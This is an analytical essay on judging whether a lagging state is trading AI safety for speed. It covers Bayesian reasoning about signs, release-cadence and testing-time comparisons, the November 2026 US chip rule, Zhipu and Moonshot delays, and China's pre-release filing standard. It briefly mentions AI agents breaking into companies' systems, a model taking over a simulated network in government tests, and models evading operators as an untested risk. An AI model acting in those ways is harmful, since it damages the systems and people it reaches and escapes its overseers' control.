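The likelihood ratios of two signs can be multiplied only if the signs are independent within each group of states. This means that reckless states that show the first sign are no more likely than other reckless states to show the second, and the same is true among competing states. If a second rare sign met this condition and also had a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds would go from 0.25 to 2.5 with the first sign and to 25 with both, a probability of 96%.

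Signs with a common cause are not independent evidence. A chip shortage may lead a laboratory both to cut its testing and to train on a stronger model's answers. A government order to accelerate may lead developers to release sooner and regulators to review faster. An analyst who treats the earlier releases and the faster reviews as separate evidence counts the order twice.

The remedy is to estimate how probable the second sign is under each explanation, given that the first has appeared. If the second always appears when the first does, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of recklessness stays at 71%. If, among states that show the first sign, the second appears in 90% of reckless ones and 60% of competing ones, its ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to about 79%.

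People find it hard to judge whether pieces of evidence are independent. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which users of Heuer's method tended to rate two perfectly correlated facts as though they were independent. The tendency grew stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. It is easy to make the same mistake with news reports, since five newspapers that rely on the same unnamed official have only one source between them.

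### Four comparisons

An analyst still needs a basis for estimating the two probabilities behind each ratio, especially the one for states that are merely competing. Comparisons provide it by showing what developers do when they are not behind, are less far behind, or are not under state direction.

The simplest way to tell them apart is to compare the laggard with the leader. Suppose average testing before release falls from 10 weeks to 6 in the lagging state and from 12 weeks to 7 in the leading state. The laggard lost 40% of its testing time and the leader about 42%, so the laggard's fall is not evidence that it cut testing because it was behind. A cause that affected both states, such as better automated tests or impatient customers, would explain it. If the leader had gone only from 12 weeks to 11, three of the laggard's four lost weeks would need an explanation that applied to the laggard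 alone.

However, the leader's behaviour depends partly on the laggard's. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts its precautions because a rival has come close, and volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to choose Unsafe more often after an opponent had done so. If the laggard cut its tests first and the leader copied it, testing would fall similarly at both, even though the laggard had started the cuts. Checking who cut first helps show whether this happened, as does a comparison with a third group of developers that competes less directly with either side.

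A second approach is to compare the lagging state's behaviour before and after a dated event that changed the gap. If being behind drives the behaviour, testing should change after the event, and a decline that had already begun can't be its effect. The American restrictions on rented computing power in November 2026 probably widened the gap, but they also left Chinese laboratories with fewer chips to run tests on, so a later drop in testing could come from the wider gap or the chip shortage. A surprise launch by an American company is a better event to study, because it widens the gap overnight without changing the laggard's chips or staff.

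The race models disagree about whether a wider gap makes a laggard more careful or more willing to gamble. Analysts should therefore write down which result they expect before they look at the evidence, or they will be able to fit either one to their suspicions. Heuer's chapter also recommends naming the telling events in advance, because this makes them harder to explain away.

Neither of these comparisons is enough to show recklessness. A company that loses customers to a better American model has ordinary commercial reasons to hurry, so a reaction to the gap shows only that lagging affects behaviour. The direct way to look for a lowered standard is to compare a developer with its own past. Suppose a laboratory checked its last model for five dangers and published the results, then checked a stronger model for only three. The laboratory knew how to run the two missing checks, so a lack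 of skill is unlikely to explain the change, but a lack of chips might. It may also have had a good reason to drop them, such as an earlier test that had already ruled out those dangers.

This comparison favours laboratories that never set a standard, because they have nothing to fall below. It can also miss a decline when the number of tests stays the same. A model that can break into a corporate network needs more checking than one that can't, so a developer that runs the same five tests on both may be accepting more risk than before.

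The last comparison is between state-directed and private developers in the same country, which face the same foreign rival and export controls and much the same domestic rules. If only the state-directed laboratories cut their testing, the government is a more likely cause. If both groups cut testing equally, the cause could be the market, the chip shortage or a rule that applies to everyone. But a private company can take public money and follow unpublished instructions, which would make the two groups look alike even where the government was responsible.

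Together, the comparisons can rule out more explanations than any one of them alone. Suppose a state-directed laboratory in the lagging country cuts its testing from 10 weeks to 6 soon after a surprise American launch, while private laboratories there stay at 10 weeks and American ones at 12. A worldwide trend is unlikely because American testing times did not change. A general chip shortage is also unlikely because it should have affected the private laboratories too. Government pressure is still a possible explanation, or this laboratory may just have had a worse year than the others. If its records showed that it had skipped checks it used to consider necessary, recklessness would be the better explanation.

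### Few cases and uncertain gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* notes that the theorem is useful for inferring causes from effects because it is often fairly easy to find how probable an effect is with or without a given cause. For example, doctors can count how many patients with a disease test positive. But nobody has a list of states known to have been reckless with AI, and only two countries are close enough to the frontier to compare. An analyst would need to examine about 100 competing states without seeing a sign to be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than 3% of such states.

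The probabilities in any real case will be judgments, and small errors in them matter most for the signs that look strongest. If the rare sign in the example appeared in 10% of competing states instead of 3%, seeing it would raise the probability of recklessness to 43%, not 71%. Counting model releases instead of states gives more cases, but ten releases by one company reflect the same managers and habits, so they aren't ten independent observations.

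Pooling several people's judgments can reduce error. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them over all 50 analysts, the error fell by 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few people, so even a small team could gain from it. Averaging won't remove an error that everyone on the team shares.

The size of the gap is also uncertain, and a government acts on the gap it believes in, as the United States did in the missile race of the late 1950s. In 2026, published estimates of China's lag in AI ranged from almost nothing to nine months. If Chinese leaders believed the lowest figure and an analyst used the highest, the analyst would expect a reaction to a gap that the leaders thought barely existed. It is better to date a change in the gap from when the leaders could have learned of it, then look at what they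 did next. Their speeches are weaker evidence, since a government may exaggerate its lag to win a budget or play it down to impress a rival.

### Observers who expect to find recklessness

An analyst who already suspects the lagging state will tend to see each new sign as confirmation. Heuer thought that comparing several explanations side by side would help, but the evidence for this is poor. *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020) reports an experiment using a disguised version of the intelligence about Iraqi biological and nuclear weapons that Washington used to justify the 2003 invasion. The version of Heuer's method that British analysts were learning at the time had no statistically significant effect on the tendency to favour what one already believes or the tendency to weigh evidence by the order in which it arrives.

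Numbers don't remove the problem either, because a suspicious analyst can start with a 50% probability that the state is reckless instead of 20%, and guess that merely competing states hardly ever show the sign. But if two analysts reach 91% and 34% from the same sign, they can use their numbers to check whether they disagree about how strongly it points to recklessness or about how likely recklessness was before they saw it.

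One safeguard against bias is to have someone who doesn't know which country is under study estimate how often ordinary competitors show the sign. Another is to swap the names. If an analyst would blame commercial pressure when an American company cuts its testing from 10 weeks to 6, the same cut by a Chinese company needs further evidence before it counts as recklessness.

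## Do faster releases show that safety work is being squeezed?

Safety testing comes late in a model's development, when the launch is close and each week of delay means lost sales. If a developer starts releasing models faster, it may have cut testing time, or it may have saved time through better chips, better tools or the reuse of an older model, none of which reduces safety.

Analysts can measure speed in two ways. Release cadence is the time between a developer's successive major models, which anyone can work out from launch announcements. The training-to-launch interval is the time between the end of a model's main training run and its public release. This interval is more relevant because most testing happens during it, but outsiders rarely know when the training run ended.

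### Does China release faster than the United States?

How fast releases seem to come depends on which ones count as major, and companies number their models as they like. The table below counts a flagship model if its version number is at least half a point higher than the previous entry's, and gives intervals in calendar months. It leaves out OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, reasoning models that appeared in 2025 under separate names.

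| Developer | Major releases | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (July 2025), K2.5 (January 2026), K3 (July 2026) | 6, 6 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5 (July 2025), GLM-5 (February 2026) | 7, then at least 10 |
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024), V4 (April 2026) | 16 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (February 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.5 (April 2026), GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 6, 8, 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Opus 5 (July 2026), Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 6, 8, 2 |

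The four completed Chinese intervals average almost nine months, while the six American intervals average just under six months. DeepSeek's long interval accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the Chinese average is a little over six months, so on this measure Chinese developers release no faster than American ones and possibly more slowly.

The proposed sign is shorter intervals between releases, and these are also easier to find in the United States than in China. OpenAI took 23 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, though it released several differently named models in between, and has since taken five to eight months for each step. Moonshot's interval hasn't changed, and Zhipu's has grown.

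A different counting rule would change some of these figures. Moonshot built K2.5 by training K2's base model further, so counting only new base models would put a year between K2 and K3. Counting every numbered update makes every developer look much faster. Zhipu released four updates in the nine months after GLM-5, or one every 2.3 months. OpenAI released seven models in the 13 months after GPT-5, ending with GPT-6 Astra, or one every 1.9 months.

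Leaving out the small updates is risky because some add dangerous abilities. Zhipu's model card for *GLM-5.3* (August 2026) states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from tuning after the main training run. Its cyberattack skills grew faster than Zhipu expected, and it more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of turning software flaws into working attacks. According to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026), Zhipu reported that the model had found over 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects. A model like that needs fresh testing even though it is numbered as a minor update.

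### Why the time from training to launch is mostly guesswork

GPT-4 is the best-known case of a long wait between training and release. Training ended in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card, a document describing the model's risks and tests. OpenAI launched GPT-4 about seven months later, on 14 March 2023, and spent the time testing the model, trying to provoke harmful answers and tuning it to refuse harmful requests.

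Even here, the end date is debatable. Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing search engine in early February 2023 and confirmed on the day of GPT-4's launch that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4. The interval is about a month shorter if it ends at that first public use.

For most later models, nobody outside the company knows the starting date. Some developers do publish a data cutoff, the date of the newest material in the training data. The main training run cannot have ended before that date, so the time from cutoff to launch is an upper limit on the interval. Anthropic gave March 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 4 and launched it on 22 May, so the interval was less than 12 weeks. The limit can be very loose. Most of GPT-4's data ended in September 2021, 18 months before launch, but the true interval was about seven months. The limit also fails if a developer adds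 newer material during tuning and reports the date of that material as the cutoff.

Chinese developers have left fewer clues. The best recent one is a plan that Zhipu didn't carry out. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, Zhipu had hoped to finish training its GLM-5.5 model and release it by the end of 2026. If training was still under way when Reuters published the story on 26 November, Zhipu planned to leave at most about five weeks between the end of training and launch.

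| Model | Time from end of training to launch | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 7 months | OpenAI gave both dates |
| Claude Opus 4 | Less than 12 weeks | Upper limit from the data cutoff |
| GLM-5.5 | About 5 weeks or less, planned | One unnamed source |
| GLM-5.4 | About 9 months or more | Built on GLM-5, which came out in February 2026 |

These figures can't support a ranking because Zhipu's interval may start after tuning, while OpenAI's interval for GPT-4 includes months of tuning. A developer can also shorten the interval without removing any checks by testing early versions before training ends.

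The measure fails badly for GLM-5.4, in the last row. Zhipu made that model by adapting the finished GLM-5, so the interval from the main run to launch was nine months, longer than GPT-4's. But Zhipu spent an unknown part of that time improving the model and releasing other versions of it, so the interval doesn't show how long anyone tested GLM-5.4.

A finished model may also wait for reasons unrelated to safety. In mid-2025 DeepSeek reportedly delayed a launch because it lacked the chips to serve customers at a reasonable speed. According to Mint, Moonshot had launched Kimi K2 without enough chips and had to apologise for how slow it was. A company can also use a new model for its own programming and research for months before selling it. That lengthens the interval before release, but it may bring the danger forward, since a model that can attack computer networks would already be running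 inside the company.

### The American chip rule of November 2026

Late in 2026 the American government gave Chinese developers a new reason to slow down. For several years they had been barred from buying the most advanced American chips but could rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, partly to serve this demand, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

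The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against this practice on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), aims to weaken the ability of companies from China and other listed countries to train advanced models on American chips. The Bureau argues that access to that much computing power could help them develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If Chinese releases now slow down, the rule will be having part of its intended effect.

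The licence requirement for chips in foreign data centres applies once the computing power provided to these companies exceeds 12 million points of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of chip power. Reuters put that at roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that an operator must add up the power of data centres it has linked to work as one, so it cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster across several buildings. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts using them for Chinese customers above the threshold.

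A Chinese company also cannot simply have a foreign firm train a model for it. A supplier needs a licence when someone uses remote computing power to train models for companies from the listed countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The Bureau also began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they report their shipments. A separate exemption lets data centres run recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

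The Bureau will decide licence applications case by case, and operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the term the American government has officially adopted in place of "AI".) Some operators may stop sooner for fear of punishment over past business, because the Bureau maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of rental. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about earlier arrangements contestable.

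Companies reacted within days. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited by Reuters. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to use advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

### The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date. One of Reuters' sources said the new rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A first-quarter launch would come 11 to 13 months after GLM-5, compared with the seven months between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5.

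The rule can't explain the whole delay. It had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the missed date, and the same source blamed the earlier delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective defences against distillation. It is also surprising that a rule about rented American chips would affect Zhipu, which trained GLM-5 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026). One possible explanation is that Zhipu doesn't have enough Chinese chips to train GLM-5.5, which has about four times as many parameters as GLM-5.

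Moonshot is more exposed because it rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects its usual six-month gap between major releases to grow to at least 12 months if it loses all overseas computing power, because China lacks the spare capacity to replace it. The person estimated that the next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027.

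This forecast depends on a condition that may not be met. The Bureau could grant some licences, and data centres below the threshold don't need one. Moonshot has stepped up its search for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. The company may also have a motive to exaggerate, since looking badly hurt helps a company that wants looser American rules or money from Beijing. On the other hand, the sources spoke anonymously about a weakness that could worry Moonshot's investors.

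Kyle Chan told VOA that defences against distillation mostly hamper tuning, and so affect the smaller releases between flagships. Limits on rented chips instead affect the long main training runs that new flagships need. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, also quoted by VOA, expects the effects to vary between developers. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. A general decision in Beijing to be more careful would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

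### Losing chips slows the careful and the careless alike

Training a given model takes longer on fewer chips. DeepSeek reported that V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That comes to about 57 days. On 750 H100s, roughly the most that a data centre can now offer a Chinese company without a licence, the same work would take about 155 days, ignoring the H100's faster connections. V3 dates from 2024, so a 2027 flagship would probably need far more computation.

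Having fewer chips can lengthen the time between a developer's releases even while it cuts its testing. Suppose a laboratory spends three months on the main training run, two on tuning and one on testing, and so releases a model every six months. Then it loses half its chips, so the main run takes six months and the tuning four. The laboratory responds by cutting testing from a month to a week, and its next model comes out after a little over ten months. Someone watching only the release dates would see that the laboratory had slowed down and might think it had become more careful.

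Releases can also speed up while safety testing increases. If the laboratory doubled its chips instead, the main run would take six weeks and the tuning a month. It could then double its testing to two months and still release a model every four and a half months. An analyst who treated faster releases as a sign of recklessness would wrongly conclude that the laboratory had become less careful.

Analysts can learn only a limited amount from the timing of the next Chinese releases. A long wait for Moonshot's Kimi K4 would be consistent with a chip shortage, whatever the company thinks about risk. Releasing K4 on the old schedule wouldn't prove recklessness either. It would arrive around January 2027, before the licence deadline, when Moonshot may still have most of its rented chips. Moonshot could also meet that date with a smaller model or by building on K3. Stronger evidence would be a new,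 larger model released on the old schedule in the second half of 2027, after Moonshot had lost its overseas chips and found no replacement. The company would have had to cut back on some step, possibly testing.

### What GLM-5.4 does and does not show

Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a rebuilt version of GLM-5, on 23 November 2026, the month for which it had planned GLM-5.5. The new model runs data through 28 of its layers twice, and the second pass refines the result of the first. Zhipu claims that this lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion parameters. In a trial on a much smaller model, the method raised the total cost of training by only about 10%, according to the Russian report *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), which adds that Zhipu had published neither independent results nor full tables of test scores.

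GLM-5.4 shows that a developer can keep releasing models steadily while its flagship is late. It came out about three months after GLM-5.3, which was released in mid-August, and that is close to Zhipu's usual time between updates. A count of all releases would therefore not show the delay.

The release doesn't show that Zhipu had overcome its shortage of chips, since adapting an old model takes much less computing power than training a new one. The comparison with models three or four times its size is the company's own claim. The model was not a reaction to the American rule, since Zhipu could hardly have designed, trained and launched it in the four days after the rule took effect. Zhipu may have brought the launch forward, though, to cover for GLM-5.5.

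The evidence on safety is mixed. Zhipu made GLM-5.4 available to paying subscribers immediately but held back the downloadable parameters until it had finished strengthening the model's safeguards. It also delayed access through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their products, until a safety evaluation was complete, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. Subscribers were therefore using the model before Zhipu had finished evaluating it, as would happen in a rushed launch. But Zhipu could still correct or withdraw the model while it ran on the company's own servers, and it delayed releasing the parameters, which it couldn't have undone.

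Xataka, a Spanish technology site, sees a commercial motive. Zhipu had become well known by giving models away and could now charge for one, with safety as the official reason. That may be right, though Zhipu could also have been concerned about safety. It would have had a strong reason to invent a safety delay if it wanted subscribers, but little reason if it had decided to drop its precautions to catch up.

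### Measuring the time spent on testing

Faster releases are weak evidence of recklessness because companies speed up for many ordinary reasons, so the likelihood ratio can't be far above 1. Chinese developers also haven't sped up. That would normally count slightly against recklessness, but a shortage of chips would hold back a reckless developer too. Chinese release dates since 2025 should therefore barely change an analyst's opinion about recklessness.

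The interval between training and launch would be a somewhat better measure than release frequency if developers published both dates, but it still combines testing with tuning, waiting for chips and internal use. The useful part is testing time per model, the number of days from when testers receive a nearly final version to launch. Two laboratories might both release a model every 26 weeks, even though one tests for eight weeks and the other for one.

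Some figures on testing time exist for the United States, the leader. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with o3, when testers had had up to six months with GPT-4. The figures came from unnamed people, and OpenAI could argue that better automated tests now do in hours what once took people weeks. A drop that large still needs explaining, but it happened at the company that was ahead. An analyst who found the same drop at Moonshot or Zhipu would have to take that into account before attributing it to the pressure of being behind.

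Testing time also has to be judged against what the model can do. A week may be enough for an update that only writes better prose, but it is short for a model like GLM-5.3. Extra staff and chips can also shorten testing without weakening it. A drop in a developer's testing time would therefore be most suspicious if its models had become more dangerous and it had added neither staff nor chips.

For open-weight models, outsiders can already see part of the time available for safety testing. Chinese developers have begun to offer a model on their own servers first and publish the parameters later, and both dates are public. Moonshot planned to wait 11 days with Kimi K3, and British and American government testers published their findings on the seventh day. Zhipu promised the parameters of GLM-5.3 two weeks after launch, and released them with a new licence condition that requires very large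 providers to undergo a safety review. It gave no date for GLM-5.4. The wait doesn't prove that anyone is testing, but it is the last chance to find a fault before the parameters are published and can't be recalled. If Chinese developers shortened the wait as their models grew more capable, that would be better evidence of squeezed safety work than any change in how often they release models.

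## Is the lagging state loosening what it requires before release?

A government can save its developers time by requiring less before a service opens to the public, or by checking the service faster. China clearly required less in 2023, when it softened its draft rules on generative AI while its leaders thought the country had fallen behind. Since 2025 it has mostly added requirements. But these rules deal mainly with political content and other harmful speech, so changes to them are weak evidence about whether China will accept more danger from cyberattacks or from systems that escape human control.

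### How a service gets through the filing procedure

The legal basis for China's pre-release requirements is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before launch. The Measures apply only to services for the Chinese public, so research and a company's internal tools fall outside them (Hogue-Spears, 2026, *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*).

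A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out the tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

1. The provider checks its training data. It must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". When people check a random sample of at least 4,000 items, at least 96% must be clean.
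2. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and software checks at least 1,000. In each check, 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
3. The provider tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a similar sample that it ought to answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics.
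4. The provider applies through its local cyberspace office, and the Cyberspace Administration completes the filing. The regulator's own teams have also audited models, concentrating on politically sensitive questions, according to a July 2025 paper by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.
5. The service opens, and must display the model's name and filing number. After an important update, the provider has to repeat the assessment in-house.

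An app built on a filed model needs only the local registration, which is reasonable if the app just passes on the model's answers. But an app can give the model new tools, such as access to email or a company's servers, and Hogue-Spears warns that such a change can take a model beyond what its original filing covered.

It isn't clear how strictly regulators apply these requirements. CSET doubts that they can enforce the standard's tougher parts, given the fierce competition and rapid updates in the Chinese industry. Some of the companies that take the test, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, also helped draft the standard. Even so, the final text has much more detail on good practice than the 2024 draft, the opposite of what happened to the 2023 rules.

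### What the tests measure

Eight of the 31 risks are listed under socialist core values. They include inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy, and two are answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine. The standard sets the topics of at least 1,130 questions in the bank, and 850 of those (75%) must be about core values or discrimination.

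The 31 risks don't include a model's ability to break into a computer network, help someone make a biological weapon or evade its operators. An assessor could ask about these under "terrorism" or "endangering national security", but nothing in the list requires it. The questions also test what a model is willing to answer, not what it can do with tools and several hours to work. British and American testers gave Kimi K3 both and found that it could take over a simulated corporate network.

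The pass mark is also a weak measure of safety because it applies to the average over all topics. A provider needs only 50 questions on terrorism and extremism in a bank of 2,000, so a model that answered all of them badly and everything else well would score about 97.5%. It could also pass the refusal test, where a topic may have as few as 20 of the 500 questions, or 4%, and the model may miss 5%. An average may be good enough for embarrassing remarks, but a model that gives dangerous instructions on even one topic is unsafe.

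A looser filing procedure would not necessarily make China's AI more dangerous. For example, if the regulator halved the number of political questions, developers could launch sooner and criminals would get no extra help with hacking.

### The softening of 2023

The Cyberspace Administration published a draft of its generative AI rules on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, picked out the demand that training data and answers be "true and accurate" as a hurdle that chatbots might never clear. A note added to his paper after the final text came out in July calls the new version significantly less restrictive. The main changes were these:

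| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China only |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
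| Assessment and filing | Every service offered to the public | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Unlawful answers | Filter them, and retrain the model within three months so that they don't recur | Stop and remove them, retrain the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No fixed amounts; penalties under existing laws, warnings and suspension |

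The ban on content that violates socialist core values stayed in place. The duty to file also stayed, at least for the public chatbots that worried the regulator most.

Singer and Sheehan describe how the change came about. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested amendments, and large companies lobbied quietly. One of those companies was Baidu, which had opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft appeared. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, was the second of seven bodies to sign the final text, and the order of signatures roughly indicates influence in the Chinese system. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase drawn from a party slogan.

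That slogan is about the closest thing in the public record to an official argument for trading safety for speed. But the episode falls short of recklessness. The draft was never in force, so Beijing did not lower a standard it had been applying. Some of what it dropped was impossible to meet, since no language model can guarantee true answers. Most of the rest had little to do with dangerous abilities. The exception is the narrower scope, which lets a company develop a model with serious hacking skills and use it internally without any assessment under these rules. The United States had no binding rule for that case either.

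The final rules also gave companies a licence-like hurdle for chatbots that they had not faced before. Chinese companies held back chatbot launches for months while the regulator finished its work, according to Outlook India. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Measures took effect and nine months after ChatGPT's release. If Beijing had put catching up above everything else, it could have let Baidu launch in the spring and written the rules afterwards.

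### Does Beijing loosen when it feels behind?

Singer and Sheehan think that 2023 was part of a cycle. In their account, Beijing uses technology as an engine of growth when it feels technologically weak, and reasserts control when it feels strong. They divide the years since 2017 into four eras:

| Era | Beijing's view of its position in AI | Economy | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% a year | Very few; heavy investment |
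| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in fields such as facial recognition | 2.3% growth in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes; large fines for technology companies |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softened generative AI rules; plans for a general AI law delayed |
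| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Labelling rules; closer supervision of DeepSeek |

If this is right, looser rules are a sign that a state feels behind. But the eras don't isolate the effect of feeling behind, because other things changed at the same time. When ChatGPT appeared, China was also coming out of its pandemic lockdowns with a property crisis, street protests and local governments that could not pay salaries. A government in that position would have had reason to go easy on its technology companies even if they had been in the lead. The earlier crackdown is just as ambiguous, since it hit private tutoring firms and the ride-hailing company Didi as well as AI, and came during a wider campaign by Xi Jinping against the power of big business.

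Singer and Sheehan acknowledge the problem, writing that technological confidence and growth moved together until 2025, when they diverged for the first time. Their figures suggest a partial exception, because growth was healthy in the first era and the rules were still light. That favours the lag as the cause, but hardly any government was regulating AI in 2017, so China's light rules need no special explanation.

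The period since 2025 is a better test. Rules tightened, which fits the view that confidence drives the cycle. If the economy drove it, they should have stayed loose. The tightening also has another possible explanation, because AI systems became more dangerous in the same period. Officials who had watched American agents break into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026 had a reason to write stricter rules, however they rated Chinese models.

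Singer and Sheehan also offer a reason for the softening unrelated to the gap or the economy. A chatbot's answer goes to one person, whereas a social media post can reach millions, so regulators may have decided that an occasional forbidden remark about Taiwan was tolerable. China also began to engage with catastrophic AI risks during the "Catch-Up" era. It issued a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and attended the British summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park the next month. Progress was slow and mostly confined to scientists, but Beijing paid more attention to the graver dangers in the same years that it relaxed its control of speech.

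The new American limits on rented computing power will test the theory. If they make Beijing feel further behind, some relaxation should follow in 2027. Easier political tests would fit the theory but have little bearing on safety. Dropping or delaying rules about agents and loss of control would be more serious.

### Are rising filing counts a sign of leniency?

The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the number of generative AI services that complete its filing procedure. There were 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to Singer and Sheehan, and 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2026 figures come in two-month batches. Digital Policy Alert covers January and February in *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and March and April in a further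 entry. The later batches are in TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Period | National filings | Filings per month | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2023 | 64 | 14 | – |
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 | 330 |
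| January–February 2026 | 48 | 24 | 46 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 36 | 49 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 60 | 68 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 62 | 133 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 67 | 224 |

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing. Of these, 497 did so in 2026, already more than in the whole of 2025. Local registrations rose even faster, to 955.

Chinese state media reported in January 2024 that regulators had approved more than 40 AI models in six months, 14 of them in a single week. That pace could be read as leniency by a lagging state, and the Reuters report carried by Asia Financial described China as rushing to catch up with the United States.

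But practice would also shorten approval times. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) recalls that some companies at first waited several months for a decision, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. The officials who first met companies about their algorithms in 2022 had only a crude understanding of the technology. They understand it much better after years of writing tests and reviewing results, and Sheehan thinks enforcement has become more streamlined and more reasonable as a result. Developers have had practice too, and the requirements are now published in detail, so a company can prepare its evidence before it applies.

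Demand has also grown. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026, up from 602 million six months earlier, and use of AI assistants and office tools more than doubled in a year, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026). The growth in office tools fits the boom in local registrations especially well, since many such tools run on someone else's model. The registration counts also don't measure the number of models or companies, because one company can file several services, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

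The official announcements list only approvals. If 100 companies apply one year and 50 pass, and 200 apply the next year and 100 pass, the count doubles even though the regulator is just as strict. To detect leniency, an analyst would need the number of refusals, the usual waiting time, or, best of all, the results of giving the same questions to services filed in 2023 and in 2026. If the newer services did worse on questions that the standard treats as essential, the regulator would have become more lenient. Without such data, the counts shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how reckless the state is.

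### What Beijing has added since 2025

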